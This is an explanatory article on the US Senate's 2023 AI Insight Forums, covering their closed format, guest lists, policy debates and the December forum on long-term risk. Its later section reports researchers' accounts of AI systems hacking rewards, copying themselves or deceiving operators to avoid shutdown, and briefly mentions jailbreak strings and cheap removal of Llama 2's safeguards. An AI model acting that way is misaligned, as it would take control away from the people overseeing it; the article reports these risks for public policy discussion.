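# The Schumer AI Insight Forums in the US Senate, 2023

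## What were the AI Insight Forums, and who took part?

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that four US senators hosted on Capitol Hill between 13 September and 6 December 2023. At each one, between 15 and 22 invited guests (company heads, researchers, union leaders, civil rights advocates and others) spent two to six hours discussing what Congress should do about AI, while senators and their staff listened. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, convened them with a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The forums were preparation for legislation, which the Senate's committees were still responsible for writing.

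### Why Schumer went outside the committees

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Congress spent much of the following year trying to catch up. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to*, described strong demand from businesses for tools that could write text and computer code, and growing worry about the harm such tools might do. Many lawmakers also did not want to repeat their failure to pass a law on social media.

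Schumer set out his approach in a speech at CSIS, a Washington think tank, on 21 June 2023 (transcript in CSIS, 2023). He called his plan the SAFE Innovation Framework, for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered both the use of AI by hostile states or criminals and the jobs of American workers. Accountability covered companies that might use AI to track children or bring racial bias into hiring, as well as the claims of artists and writers to credit and payment. Foundations meant democratic institutions, especially elections. Explainability meant that people should be able to learn, in simple terms, why an AI system gave them a particular answer, without the developer having to reveal its algorithms. Innovation itself was to be the "North Star". The framework contained no draft rules. Schumer left questions such as how much the federal government should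 spend, and how to balance proprietary systems against open ones, to the forums.

Schumer objected to relying on committee hearings mostly because of their speed and format. In a hearing, which is normally public, senators take turns questioning witnesses. Schumer argued that with "each member asking questions five minutes at a time on different issues", Congress would not find the right policies before the technology had changed again. He wanted people who disagreed with one another to sit at the same table and do "years of work in a matter of months". He also promised that the committees would remain the main drivers of policy.

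Not everyone thought the forums were needed. Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators to debate* (2023) reported that Congress had already held more than a dozen hearings on AI by September, and Axios's *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* observed that recent ones had earned generally good reviews. But the hosts also had a political reason for holding the forums. Heinrich and Rounds led the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group of members interested in the subject, and Heinrich argued in MeriTalk's *Senate AI Caucus Co-Chairs Preview Closed-Door AI Forum* that a divided Congress could legislate on AI only if both parties worked together. Three briefings over the summer, the last of them classified, had prepared senators for the forums.

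### How a forum ran

The hosts moderated a discussion among guests seated at a table. The forums were closed to the press and the public, which drew complaints from senators and advocacy groups. The first forum had two three-hour sessions. Seddiq, in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, reported beforehand that Schumer would lead the morning session with all 22 guests and Rounds would lead the afternoon session, to which some executives planned to send deputies. The second forum lasted three hours, and later ones lasted about two.

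Other senators came to listen. The organisers encouraged all senators to attend the first forum but told them they could not make remarks or question the speakers, according to a notice obtained by Axios (*Schumer's AI forum format details*, 2023). Senators could submit written questions, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. The restriction was odd because, as Axios had reported in July, the series was partly meant to let senators ask basic questions without fear of looking ignorant.

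The ban is well documented for the first forum, in September, but only probable for the later ones. In the same notice, the organisers described "this and future" forums as a dialogue between experts, which suggests that they planned no change. Two later accounts suggest that the rule may have been relaxed. The Washington Examiner, in *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*, wrote that the experts on 1 November answered questions from "attendees", but did not identify them. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Mike Capps, co-founder of the AI company Howso and a guest on 29 November, found the senators' questions strong and well informed. But Capps also recalled senators outside the proceedings coming in and out just to listen, so the hosts may have asked all the questions he admired. Neither account names any other senator who questioned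 a guest.

Fewer senators attended the later forums. More than 65 came to the first, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer's first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*. One guest at the fourth estimated that about ten came besides the hosts, on a day when the Senate was voting on a spending package. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press, lists two senators besides the hosts at the eighth forum and five at the ninth. Much of the audience was staff, and Capps saw around 80 of them taking notes.

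The written record is also uneven. For the first forum, the hosts released their own remarks, but the guests' side comes mainly from what they told reporters afterwards, sometimes anonymously. One attendee who spoke to Fortune (2023) withheld their name because of the forum's rules. From the second forum onwards, guests' written statements, short papers prepared for the occasion, became public. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists papers from at least 18 of the 21 guests, and the office's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists one from every guest at the last forum. The office also published *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and Miller quotes papers from the fourth, fifth and sixth forums. These papers are good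 evidence of what guests wanted senators to read, but weaker evidence of what anyone said aloud.

### The nine forums and their guests

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Guests | Among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening forum | 22 | Elon Musk (Tesla, X), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Liz Shuler (AFL-CIO) |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Steve Case (Revolution), Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study), Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) |
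| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Daron Acemoglu (MIT), Robert Atkinson (ITIF), Bonnie Castillo (National Nurses United) |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Arvind Narayanan (Princeton), Hoan Ton-That (Clearview AI), Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face) |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Jocelyn Benson (Michigan secretary of state), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Jennifer Huddleston (Cato Institute) |
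| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Mackenzie Arnold (Legal Priorities Project), Daniel Castro (ITIF), Mark Surman (Mozilla Foundation) |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Duncan Crabtree-Ireland (SAG-AFTRA), Ben Sheffner (Motion Picture Association), Cynthia Rudin (Duke) |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risk | 17 | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Jared Kaplan (Anthropic) |
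| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | Alex Karp (Palantir), Michèle Flournoy (WestExec Advisors), Patrick Toomey (ACLU) |

The guest numbers, which follow Miller, add up to 165, but four people are counted twice, so there were 161 individual guests. Lazzaro gives 165 as the number of guests. Miller counted two people who attended more than one forum, but the appendix to the hosts' policy roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that four of the guests in the table came twice. Karp, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association attended the first and ninth forums. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, attended the second and eighth.

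The appendix gives a higher total because it lists 31 people for the first forum. The nine extra people include Nick Clegg of Meta and Kent Walker of Google, and most were probably deputies who sat in for their chiefs. One of the nine, Ylli Bajraktari of Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, returned as a guest in October. By this count, 169 people filled 174 places. The hosts' figure of "more than 150 experts" is consistent with either total.

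Industry was the largest group overall but not a majority. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller classed 44 as industry, nearly 40 as civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 as academics. At the opening forum, well-known figures from technology companies made up around 60 per cent of the guests.

### The first forum and the show of hands

Schumer told Axios that he telephoned all 22 invitees to urge them to come (*Schumer previews the next AI forum*, 2023). Besides Musk and Altman, the attendees included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Bill Gates. Labour and civil rights leaders also attended, as did the heads of the film studios' trade association and the Writers Guild. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies bias in algorithms, was the only academic invited.

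Each guest had three minutes on a subject of their choice, and a general discussion followed. Musk and Schmidt spoke about existential risk, the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. Gates talked about feeding the hungry. Raji tried to draw attention to harm that AI systems were already doing. Zuckerberg raised the question of open-source models, which anyone may download, run and alter. According to two senators and another person familiar with the meeting, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology then told the room that engineers working with him had got Meta's Llama 2 model to explain how to make weaponised anthrax. A testy exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg followed.

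Schumer told reporters that he had asked the guests whether regulating AI was partly a job for government, and that "every single person raised their hands", according to the Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, gave the same account.

The question was broad enough that guests could vote yes whether they wanted the government to license every powerful model or wanted regulators to apply existing laws. Arvind Krishna of IBM voted yes but opposed the licences that some other companies supported. In remarks that IBM released in advance, he argued that licensing would favour large, well-funded incumbents. Some guests wanted a new agency for AI, while others preferred to work through existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology,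 which develops technical standards. Musk predicted afterwards that an agency would be created. The Republican Speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, had already said that none was needed.

The attendee who spoke to Fortune also described broad support for independent assessments of AI systems, and Schumer told reporters that Congress had to do something about deceptive election material before the 2024 vote. The companies made no new commitments. Schumer opened the October forum by reminding guests of the show of hands. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who was there, told Miller that this moved the debate on to what kind of regulation and how much.

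### Arguments at the later forums

The second forum came close to unanimity, at least on public money for research. In September Schumer had attributed a figure of $32 billion to "one person" in the room. In October he told reporters that guests considered this the minimum, and that "just about" everyone, including some very conservative people, wanted the government to spend more. According to the hosts' summary in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group report, all the guests agreed on the path set by an earlier national commission, with spending rising from $8 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $32 billion a year from 2026.

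The same guests disagreed about regulation. The week before, Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had published a manifesto that seemed to Miller to equate regulating AI with murder. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped write an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, wanted to discuss rules for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. He told Axios (*Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding*, 2023) that nobody else would take up the subject, and that one guest named him and said they should not talk about it. Schumer gave a milder account, saying that some in the room thought it "not such a worry" and others thought it was.

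The two forums on 1 November covered familiar uses of AI. For the morning session on work, Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, planned to propose shorter hours in place of layoffs, a targeted job guarantee and a safety net built on unemployment insurance. Atkinson's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), generally favours faster adoption of technology. He told Axios for *Inside Schumer's workforce and high-impact AI forums* (2023) that major effects on employment were unlikely. He wanted policy to support AI that replaces workers as well as AI that assists them, because replacement raises productivity. By contrast, Castillo, whose union represents nurses, accused hospitals of harming patients by using such technology to deskill and automate nursing. She wanted employers to have to show that a system was safe before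 using it. They stated these positions before the meeting or online, and Miller records no direct exchange between Atkinson and his critics.

Participants debated facial recognition that afternoon. Ton-That's company, Clearview AI, had built its software from photographs of people who had not consented. He reportedly told the forum that it had helped Ukraine to identify Russian soldiers and investigators to find child predators. A labour leader replied that employers had used facial recognition to watch workers, and that others had used it to identify protesters. Narayanan, a computer scientist, criticised some other products, such as software that screens job candidates by analysing video of them. He argued that senators should ask whether these tools work for anyone at all before asking whether they discriminate.

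A week later the forum on elections discussed whether existing law was enough. Hewitt described how, during the 2020 election, two activists made 85,000 automated calls, largely to Black Americans, falsely warning that voting by mail would expose them to the police and debt collectors. With AI, he told Miller, the same men could have chosen their targets better and cloned the voice of someone those voters trusted. Huddleston, of the libertarian Cato Institute, blamed the person rather than the technology in such cases and answered that voter intimidation remains illegal whatever tools people use. Hewitt's example supports her point, because the victims' side won its case under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, but it does not show that the courts could act quickly enough against a much larger campaign in the last days before a vote. Hewitt wanted developers to test their systems both before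 and after release.

The second hour of the sixth forum was about liability, and much of it concerned Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from being sued over what their users post. Arnold argued in a written statement that it should not protect chatbot makers, because generative AI creates new content and does not merely host what others have written. Castro, of ITIF, compared generative AI to a search engine, since the user types a request and the system builds its answer from other people's information. ITIF asked Congress to amend the law, partly because it feared that liability would discourage innovation. Miller reports that many in the room agreed with Arnold. They still had to work out how to divide blame when one firm supplies the data, another trains the model and a third sells the application. According to Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology,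 most guests would hold responsible whichever firm was best placed to prevent the harm.

Shortly before the seventh forum, Young said the series had produced less disagreement than he had expected, but that he still expected some over labour. Actors and film studios then disagreed over digital replicas of performers. Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, asked for a federal property right in a person's voice and likeness. He also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan Senate draft bill against digital replicas made without consent. Sheffner, for the studios, accepted that the replacement of performers without their permission was a legitimate issue for Congress to consider. But his association would not yet support the bill because it wanted stronger protection for free expression. It also argued that requiring studios to put "made with AI" labels on film scenes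 could amount to compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Both sides could accept some federal protection but disagreed about how broad it should be.

Rudin argued that in high-stakes fields such as medicine and criminal justice, the law should allow a model whose workings nobody can follow only if no equally accurate, interpretable model can be built.

On the last day, after a morning session on long-term risk, the hosts held one on national security, with the most one-sided guest list of the series. Two of the 21 guests came from civil liberties groups and one from a union; most of the others had ties to defence or technology firms. Schumer put his first questions to Schmidt, who urged more government funding, as did most of the industry guests. When several of them asked Washington to "make big bets on AI", Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical engineers,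 objected that this meant billions of dollars of public money and needed strict oversight. Toomey's ACLU and the Brennan Center for Justice protested in their papers that military and intelligence agencies had sweeping exemptions from the safeguards that bound the rest of government. Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, told Miller that nobody had proposed adopting AI carelessly and that responsible use was the background to the whole discussion. In their summary of the session, the hosts recorded agreement on staying ahead of adversaries and investing heavily to do so, but did not mention the exemptions or Biggs's objection.

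## Was it right to hold the forums in private?

The hosts had a good reason to seat rivals at one table, a weaker reason to keep the public out, and a still weaker one to stop senators from questioning the guests. In September 2023, critics in both parties attacked these arrangements together, along with the number of technology executives invited. The complaints need separate answers because the hosts could have changed any one of the arrangements and kept the rest.

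### Keeping out the public and the press

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat in Schumer's leadership team, expected technology executives to lobby over the rules for AI but objected to their doing it in secret. She told the Washington Examiner that if they wanted rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could ask for them "out in public, not behind closed doors" (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who also wanted to break up the largest technology companies, boycotted the first forum. He compared it to "a giant cocktail party for Big Tech", where monopolists would advise Congress on how to help them make more money (Communications Daily, *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum*, 2023).

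The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that assesses national AI policies, had objected even earlier, writing to Schumer in June about the closed briefings for senators that preceded the forums. According to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*, the group supported his commitment to a bipartisan law but told him that "the work of the Congress should be conducted in the open". It argued that if senators had identified risks from AI, they should record them and tell the public, an argument that also applies to the forums.

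The hosts' main reply was that people speak more frankly in private. Schumer told reporters that the guests had been able to speak "unvarnished". Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, generally preferred open meetings but thought the closed one had been more informal. He called it "not a bad step, at this moment" and hoped more open meetings would follow.

Young later gave a fuller defence in a conversation with Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who had been a guest at the eighth forum. According to the transcript on the firm's website, Young said that in an ordinary hearing senators learn what they can from experts in two or three hours and often cannot go deeply into a policy. The forums had no cameras, which he said led to "a lot of candid conversation". Before the series began, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University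 computer scientist who would attend the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they do not have to stick to public talking points, but that "there's no accountability for what's said".

It is hard to tell how much frankness the hosts gained by meeting in private. The public would probably not hear about remarks too frank to make openly, so the lack of examples proves little. Still, some guests did not need the protection. Musk talked about human extinction with reporters as well as senators. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI "will kill us all" at "above zero". Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, attended the eighth forum. The same day, Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI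 CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, published both his written statement and a central point he had made in the discussion.

### What an open hearing had already covered

A public hearing on 25 July 2023, seven weeks before the first forum, offers a test of the hosts' argument. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the session of the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows a long discussion of catastrophic risk by three witnesses speaking under oath and in front of an audience. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified that within two or three years AI systems might fill in the missing knowledge needed for large-scale biological attacks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, warned about losing control of superhuman systems. Stuart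 Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, asked for a compulsory kill switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers.

Bengio and Russell came back in December for the eighth forum, and Anthropic sent another of its founders, Jared Kaplan. Russell's paper for that forum, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), draws partly on his July testimony, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), and opens with nearly the same paragraph. He referred senators to the testimony for most of his regulatory proposals and for his citations. The hosts did not need a closed room to hear him on human extinction, since he had already put much of his case on the public record.

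Amodei's testimony also shows how a witness can handle information that should stay secret. He told the subcommittee that existing AI tools could fill in some steps of making a biological weapon, though unreliably. He did not list the steps, and his company had briefed government officials on its findings separately. Details of that kind would easily justify a closed session. But the hosts defended the forums' privacy on different grounds, as a way to get people talking.

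The forums did add disagreement among the guests, which the July hearing lacked. The three witnesses in July supported one another on most points. When Blumenthal asked about open-source models and mentioned Meta's Llama, Bengio and Amodei both warned about releasing more powerful ones, and nobody from Meta was on the panel to answer them. At the first forum, Mark Zuckerberg had to answer Tristan Harris's criticism of Llama 2 in person. At the eighth, Bengio and Russell shared a table with people who thought there was no risk of catastrophe. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, told the news site Raw Story that the meeting itself mattered more than anything said there, because the executives were competitors who "don't sit down and talk to each other".

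The hosts could have held the same meetings in public. Some executives might then have stayed away or read from a script. Communications Daily noted that Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai of Google left the Capitol without answering reporters' questions, but nobody can know what they would have done in front of cameras. This concern about executives is the only part of the hosts' case that depends on privacy, and it has the least evidence behind it.

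The drawback for the public is easier to see. No transcript exists, so outsiders depend on what participants chose to report, and those accounts differ in emphasis. After the eighth forum, Schumer told reporters that the panel had taken a calmer approach to the risks than many experts had, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Russell, by contrast, told Miller that the guests who put the risk at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. A transcript would let anyone check this serious charge. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer lists written statements from at least 15 of the 17 guests, but they predate the discussion, so they cannot show whether Russell's account of it is right.

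The organizers could have compromised by publishing transcripts after a delay or opening only some sessions. Schumer told reporters in September, according to Axios, that later forums could be open to the public, but all nine were closed.

### Senators who could not ask questions

Warren attended the first forum and was angry that senators were only allowed to listen. "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions," she told Raw Story. She also complained that senators had no chance to test their views against one another. Hawley wanted the executives to testify under oath, or at least in public. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, doubted that anyone could learn much from guests who each had three minutes to present.

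Schumer had explained the rule in July, saying he wanted the guests to talk to one another and look for solutions "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported. This worked for some senators. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who had missed all three summer briefings, told reporters that she had expected a "nothingburger" and had "learned a lot". Her examples were basic, such as why AI systems might need audits and how an algorithm could reinforce discrimination. But she could have learned all of this even if her colleagues had been allowed to ask questions. Lummis guessed that the rule was a courtesy to the famous guests, "so that they would not get challenged".

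Hawley's questioning of Amodei at the July hearing did not settle much, but it put a witness's financial ties on the record beside his advice. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic belonged to Google. Amodei could not remember exactly and suggested a share in the "low double digits". Hawley then cited press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 per cent, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct. Hawley also asked whether Google would build Anthropic's chatbot into its search engine. Amodei said that this was not happening at present and that he could not speak for the future. At the forums, questions like these had to come from the hosts or another guest, or reach the guests in writing.

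The same hearing partly supports Schumer's complaint that senators jump from one subject to another. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee used part of her time to describe how the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. But Blumenthal gave senators seven minutes each instead of five and allowed further rounds, and with only three witnesses there was time to return to a point. In a later turn, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately, and all three answered.

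Blumenthal saw no need to choose between private meetings and public hearings. He told the Washington Examiner that he had met Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, privately before Smith testified to his subcommittee, and that he would learn from any source willing to help. He also hoped that every executive at the forum would later testify under oath. The leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft had already faced public questions, which answers the charge that the forums let the industry escape scrutiny altogether but does not justify the ban. If anything, privacy made the ban harder to defend, because senators have less reason to make speeches without cameras.

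### How many seats industry had

Rounds defended the guest list by pointing out that the companies were competitors and that labour leaders, civil rights activists and academics would also attend. Young challenged the critics to name somebody who was missing. Hawley dismissed the other guests as an attempt to make the meeting look better. Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, also collected objections from people in technology. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, wrote that it was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". Triveni Gandhi of the software company Dataiku worried that Congress would favour large firms over small ones.

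The critics were right about the numbers at the first forum. The guest list that VentureBeat published has 22 names, including 12 serving chief executives and two former ones, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt. Of the 12 serving chief executives, nine ran technology companies, two headed trade associations and one, Maya Wiley, led a civil rights coalition. Counting Gates, Schmidt and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, current and former technology executives held 12 of the 22 seats. Union leaders held three.

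The later forums were more mixed. In Miller's count, industry's share was 41 per cent across the first six forums, but a little over a third without the opening session. Unions had only 13 of the first 127 guests, about one in ten, and five of those came to a single forum, the one on work. At the one-sided national security forum, civil liberties groups and unions had three seats between them.

Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor and a guest at the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first forum, which was "perhaps the most visible", but glad that later ones had included more diverse voices. The actor and director Justine Bateman had complained in October that only one of the 43 guests so far, the Writers Guild president Meredith Stiehm, was an artist. The seventh forum, on copyright, partly addressed this complaint by including a musician,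 Rick Beato, and officials from two entertainment unions.

The guest lists are also a poor guide to who was heard. The invitation to Hoan Ton-That of Clearview AI drew criticism in the press. Several attendees told Miller that Ton-That got a notable amount of airtime, partly because the format let guests speak more freely than in a hearing. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity at the same forum, wanted to say more about lending algorithms that disadvantage communities of color, but with 16 guests and two hours, she did not have time to speak again. Without a transcript, nobody can measure how often this happened.

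Young's later remarks to Casado give the critics some support. He said that senators had come away generally accepting that regulation was necessary but should be "light touch", and that the forums had helped to "keep certain colleagues honest" who might have moved aggressively to regulate. Hawley had feared this kind of outcome. But Young had said before the first forum that he was taking part to make sure Congress did not act "more boldly or over-broadly" than necessary, as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, so his later remarks are not evidence that the executives persuaded him. His account of his colleagues' conclusions is also one host's impression, given on stage to an investor in AI companies.

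### How many senators came

Attendance fell after the first forum. A reporter saw Warren going into the second too, along with J. D. Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio. But Miller lists only 11 senators who came to at least part of the two forums on 8 November, and five who came to the forum on 29 November. Besides the hosts, the only Republican on any of Miller's lists for November and December is Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who came to the ninth forum. Miller may have missed some people, but this was a poor turnout for a series meant to build agreement between the parties.

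Hearings can be just as poorly attended. The transcript of the 25 July hearing lists five senators as present, while the eighth forum had six, including the four hosts. But a senator who missed the hearing could later read every question and answer, whereas one who missed the forum had only the guests' written statements, staff notes and attendees' recollections.

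## What was said about AI as a threat to humanity?

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was the first devoted to this subject, but guests had raised it before. In September Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt spoke about existential risk, and Tristan Harris challenged Mark Zuckerberg over the dangers of Meta's open model. Harris blamed competition between companies, which he described in Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'* as "a race to just release these new capabilities".

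Max Tegmark went further in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), his paper for the October forum on innovation. He divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and "uncontrollable" systems that far exceed people at virtually all mental work. He argued that the first two kinds could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet imagined, so the government should refuse to license the third kind until it was certain that it could keep such systems in check. People who doubt the danger could accept his point about benefits. But when he wrote that systems so far beyond human ability "by definition" cannot be controlled, he assumed an answer to the main question in dispute, which safety researchers were trying to resolve.

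### Schumer asks for a probability

The eighth forum was officially about "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The hosts gave it the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in their 2024 U.S. Senate roadmap. Schumer and Young led the first hour, on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led the second, on solutions. In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer said he wanted a discussion in "concrete and sober terms". He asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen, how many breakthroughs stood between current systems and a "digital god", and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down. He also asked the guests to avoid the usual comparisons with electricity and nuclear power, which several had already used in their papers.

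Schumer began the discussion by asking all 17 guests to state, in thirty seconds or less, their p(doom), slang for the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe for humanity, and their "p(hope)". Miller reports that the question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, one guest called the exchange "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one.

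Only a few answers are public. Bourgon told Miller that his p(doom) was in the double digits. He did not think the exact figure mattered, because a coin flip, two heads in a row (one in four) and Russian roulette (one in six) were all unacceptable odds. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at ITIF, gave no number but put AGI in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven risks. Russell said several guests answered zero. Neither Miller nor Axios reports anyone's p(hope), and Schumer would not tell Axios his own p(doom).

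Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that doom was "a decision problem", unlike the weather, because people could still choose what happened. He had a point, since a single number combines how dangerous the technology is with how well the speaker expects governments to handle it. Senators might have learned more by asking for one number if Congress did nothing and another if it imposed strict licensing. As reported, the question also didn't specify a date or whether guests should assume that somebody would build AGI, so two guests with the same view of the danger could have given very different figures.

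Afterwards Schumer said that some guests were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected, Axios reported, without naming them. Young told reporters that there were many gradations between "doomsday" and "not doomsday", and that he wanted a way to measure them, according to the Washington Examiner. The guests' written statements, which could be up to five pages long, explain their views much more fully than the thirty-second answers.

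### The case for proving safety first

Bengio, Russell and Bourgon started from the same problem. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well, but they cannot read the system's goals from those numbers. As a result, nobody had solved alignment, which means making a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio described three ways a powerful system could acquire harmful goals. Someone could deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else. Its developers could try to build in safety limits and fail, as they had with chatbots that answered forbidden questions when users typed a particular string of characters. A system trained with rewards could also come to value the reward itself and take control from its operators to keep the rewards coming. In each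 case, the system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or deceiving them. Bengio also described a slower loss of control, in which organisations hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals.

Bengio wanted regulators to treat such systems like new drugs, as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Developers would have to provide the evidence before full training as well as before deployment, because a model could cause trouble while they were still training or testing it. The regulator would have an off-switch. It would also decide, instead of the company's chief executive, whether a powerful model could become open source. Russell also put the burden of proof on developers, but he would require proof only before release. He named divulging classified information and defaming real people, along with the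 self-copying and break-ins he had raised in July, as behaviours that should take a system off the market immediately.

Developers would struggle to meet either rule, since proving a system safe seems to require the understanding that these researchers said was missing. Russell accepted that "safe" was too vague a requirement, so he proposed specific red lines, which he hoped would push companies to do the research. But he also listed defamation among the errors chatbots were already making, so a strict version of his rule would probably have taken the chatbots of 2023 off the market. He did not discuss the drawbacks of doing so.

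Bourgon was the most pessimistic. He expected AI to overtake people soon after matching them, as it had in chess. He argued that its goals might differ from ours, because nobody knew how to set them, and that people would lose control to a more capable system. He compared this to the way humans have driven other species to extinction without hostility. He thought human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, although he said the systems of 2023 posed no such threat. However, unknown goals make extinction likely only if most of the goals that training might produce conflict with human survival, and Bourgon supported that premise with an analogy rather than an experiment.

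Bourgon proposed a federal office that could license the most advanced AI development, and a registry to track the location, owner and use of advanced AI chips. He also wanted an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. Members would use export controls to keep the chips from non-member countries. He focused on chips because developers needed large numbers of them to train a leading model, and they were hard to obtain.

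### The case against alarm

Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, listed "AI Doomerism" first in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023). He complained that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data, and he feared they would frighten Congress into restricting open-source models. He argued that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that might stay hidden in a closed one, and that university researchers depend on open models because they often cannot afford to build their own. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules for their own benefit, and of losing ground to China.

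Bengio also worried about a few companies or governments holding too much power. To counter this, he proposed a group of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several democracies. But he thought it too dangerous to publish the most capable models, because nobody could then keep track of the copies. He noted that removing the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 had cost only a few hundred dollars.

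Casado's argument about outside scrutiny works better for ordinary software, which a programmer can read, than for an AI model, which consists mostly of numbers. Casado wrote that recent advances had "now solved this problem". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), called reverse-engineering these networks "a very difficult problem", though he was optimistic about it. It was still unsolved in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that tools for translating its internal activity into text were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

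Omaar objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she compared the fear of AGI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She still suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to define AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case anyone built it. But if Bourgon was right about how quickly people would lose control, detecting AGI once it existed might be too late. Omaar's comparison also has a limit, which she touched on when she described research on AI safety as "still nascent".

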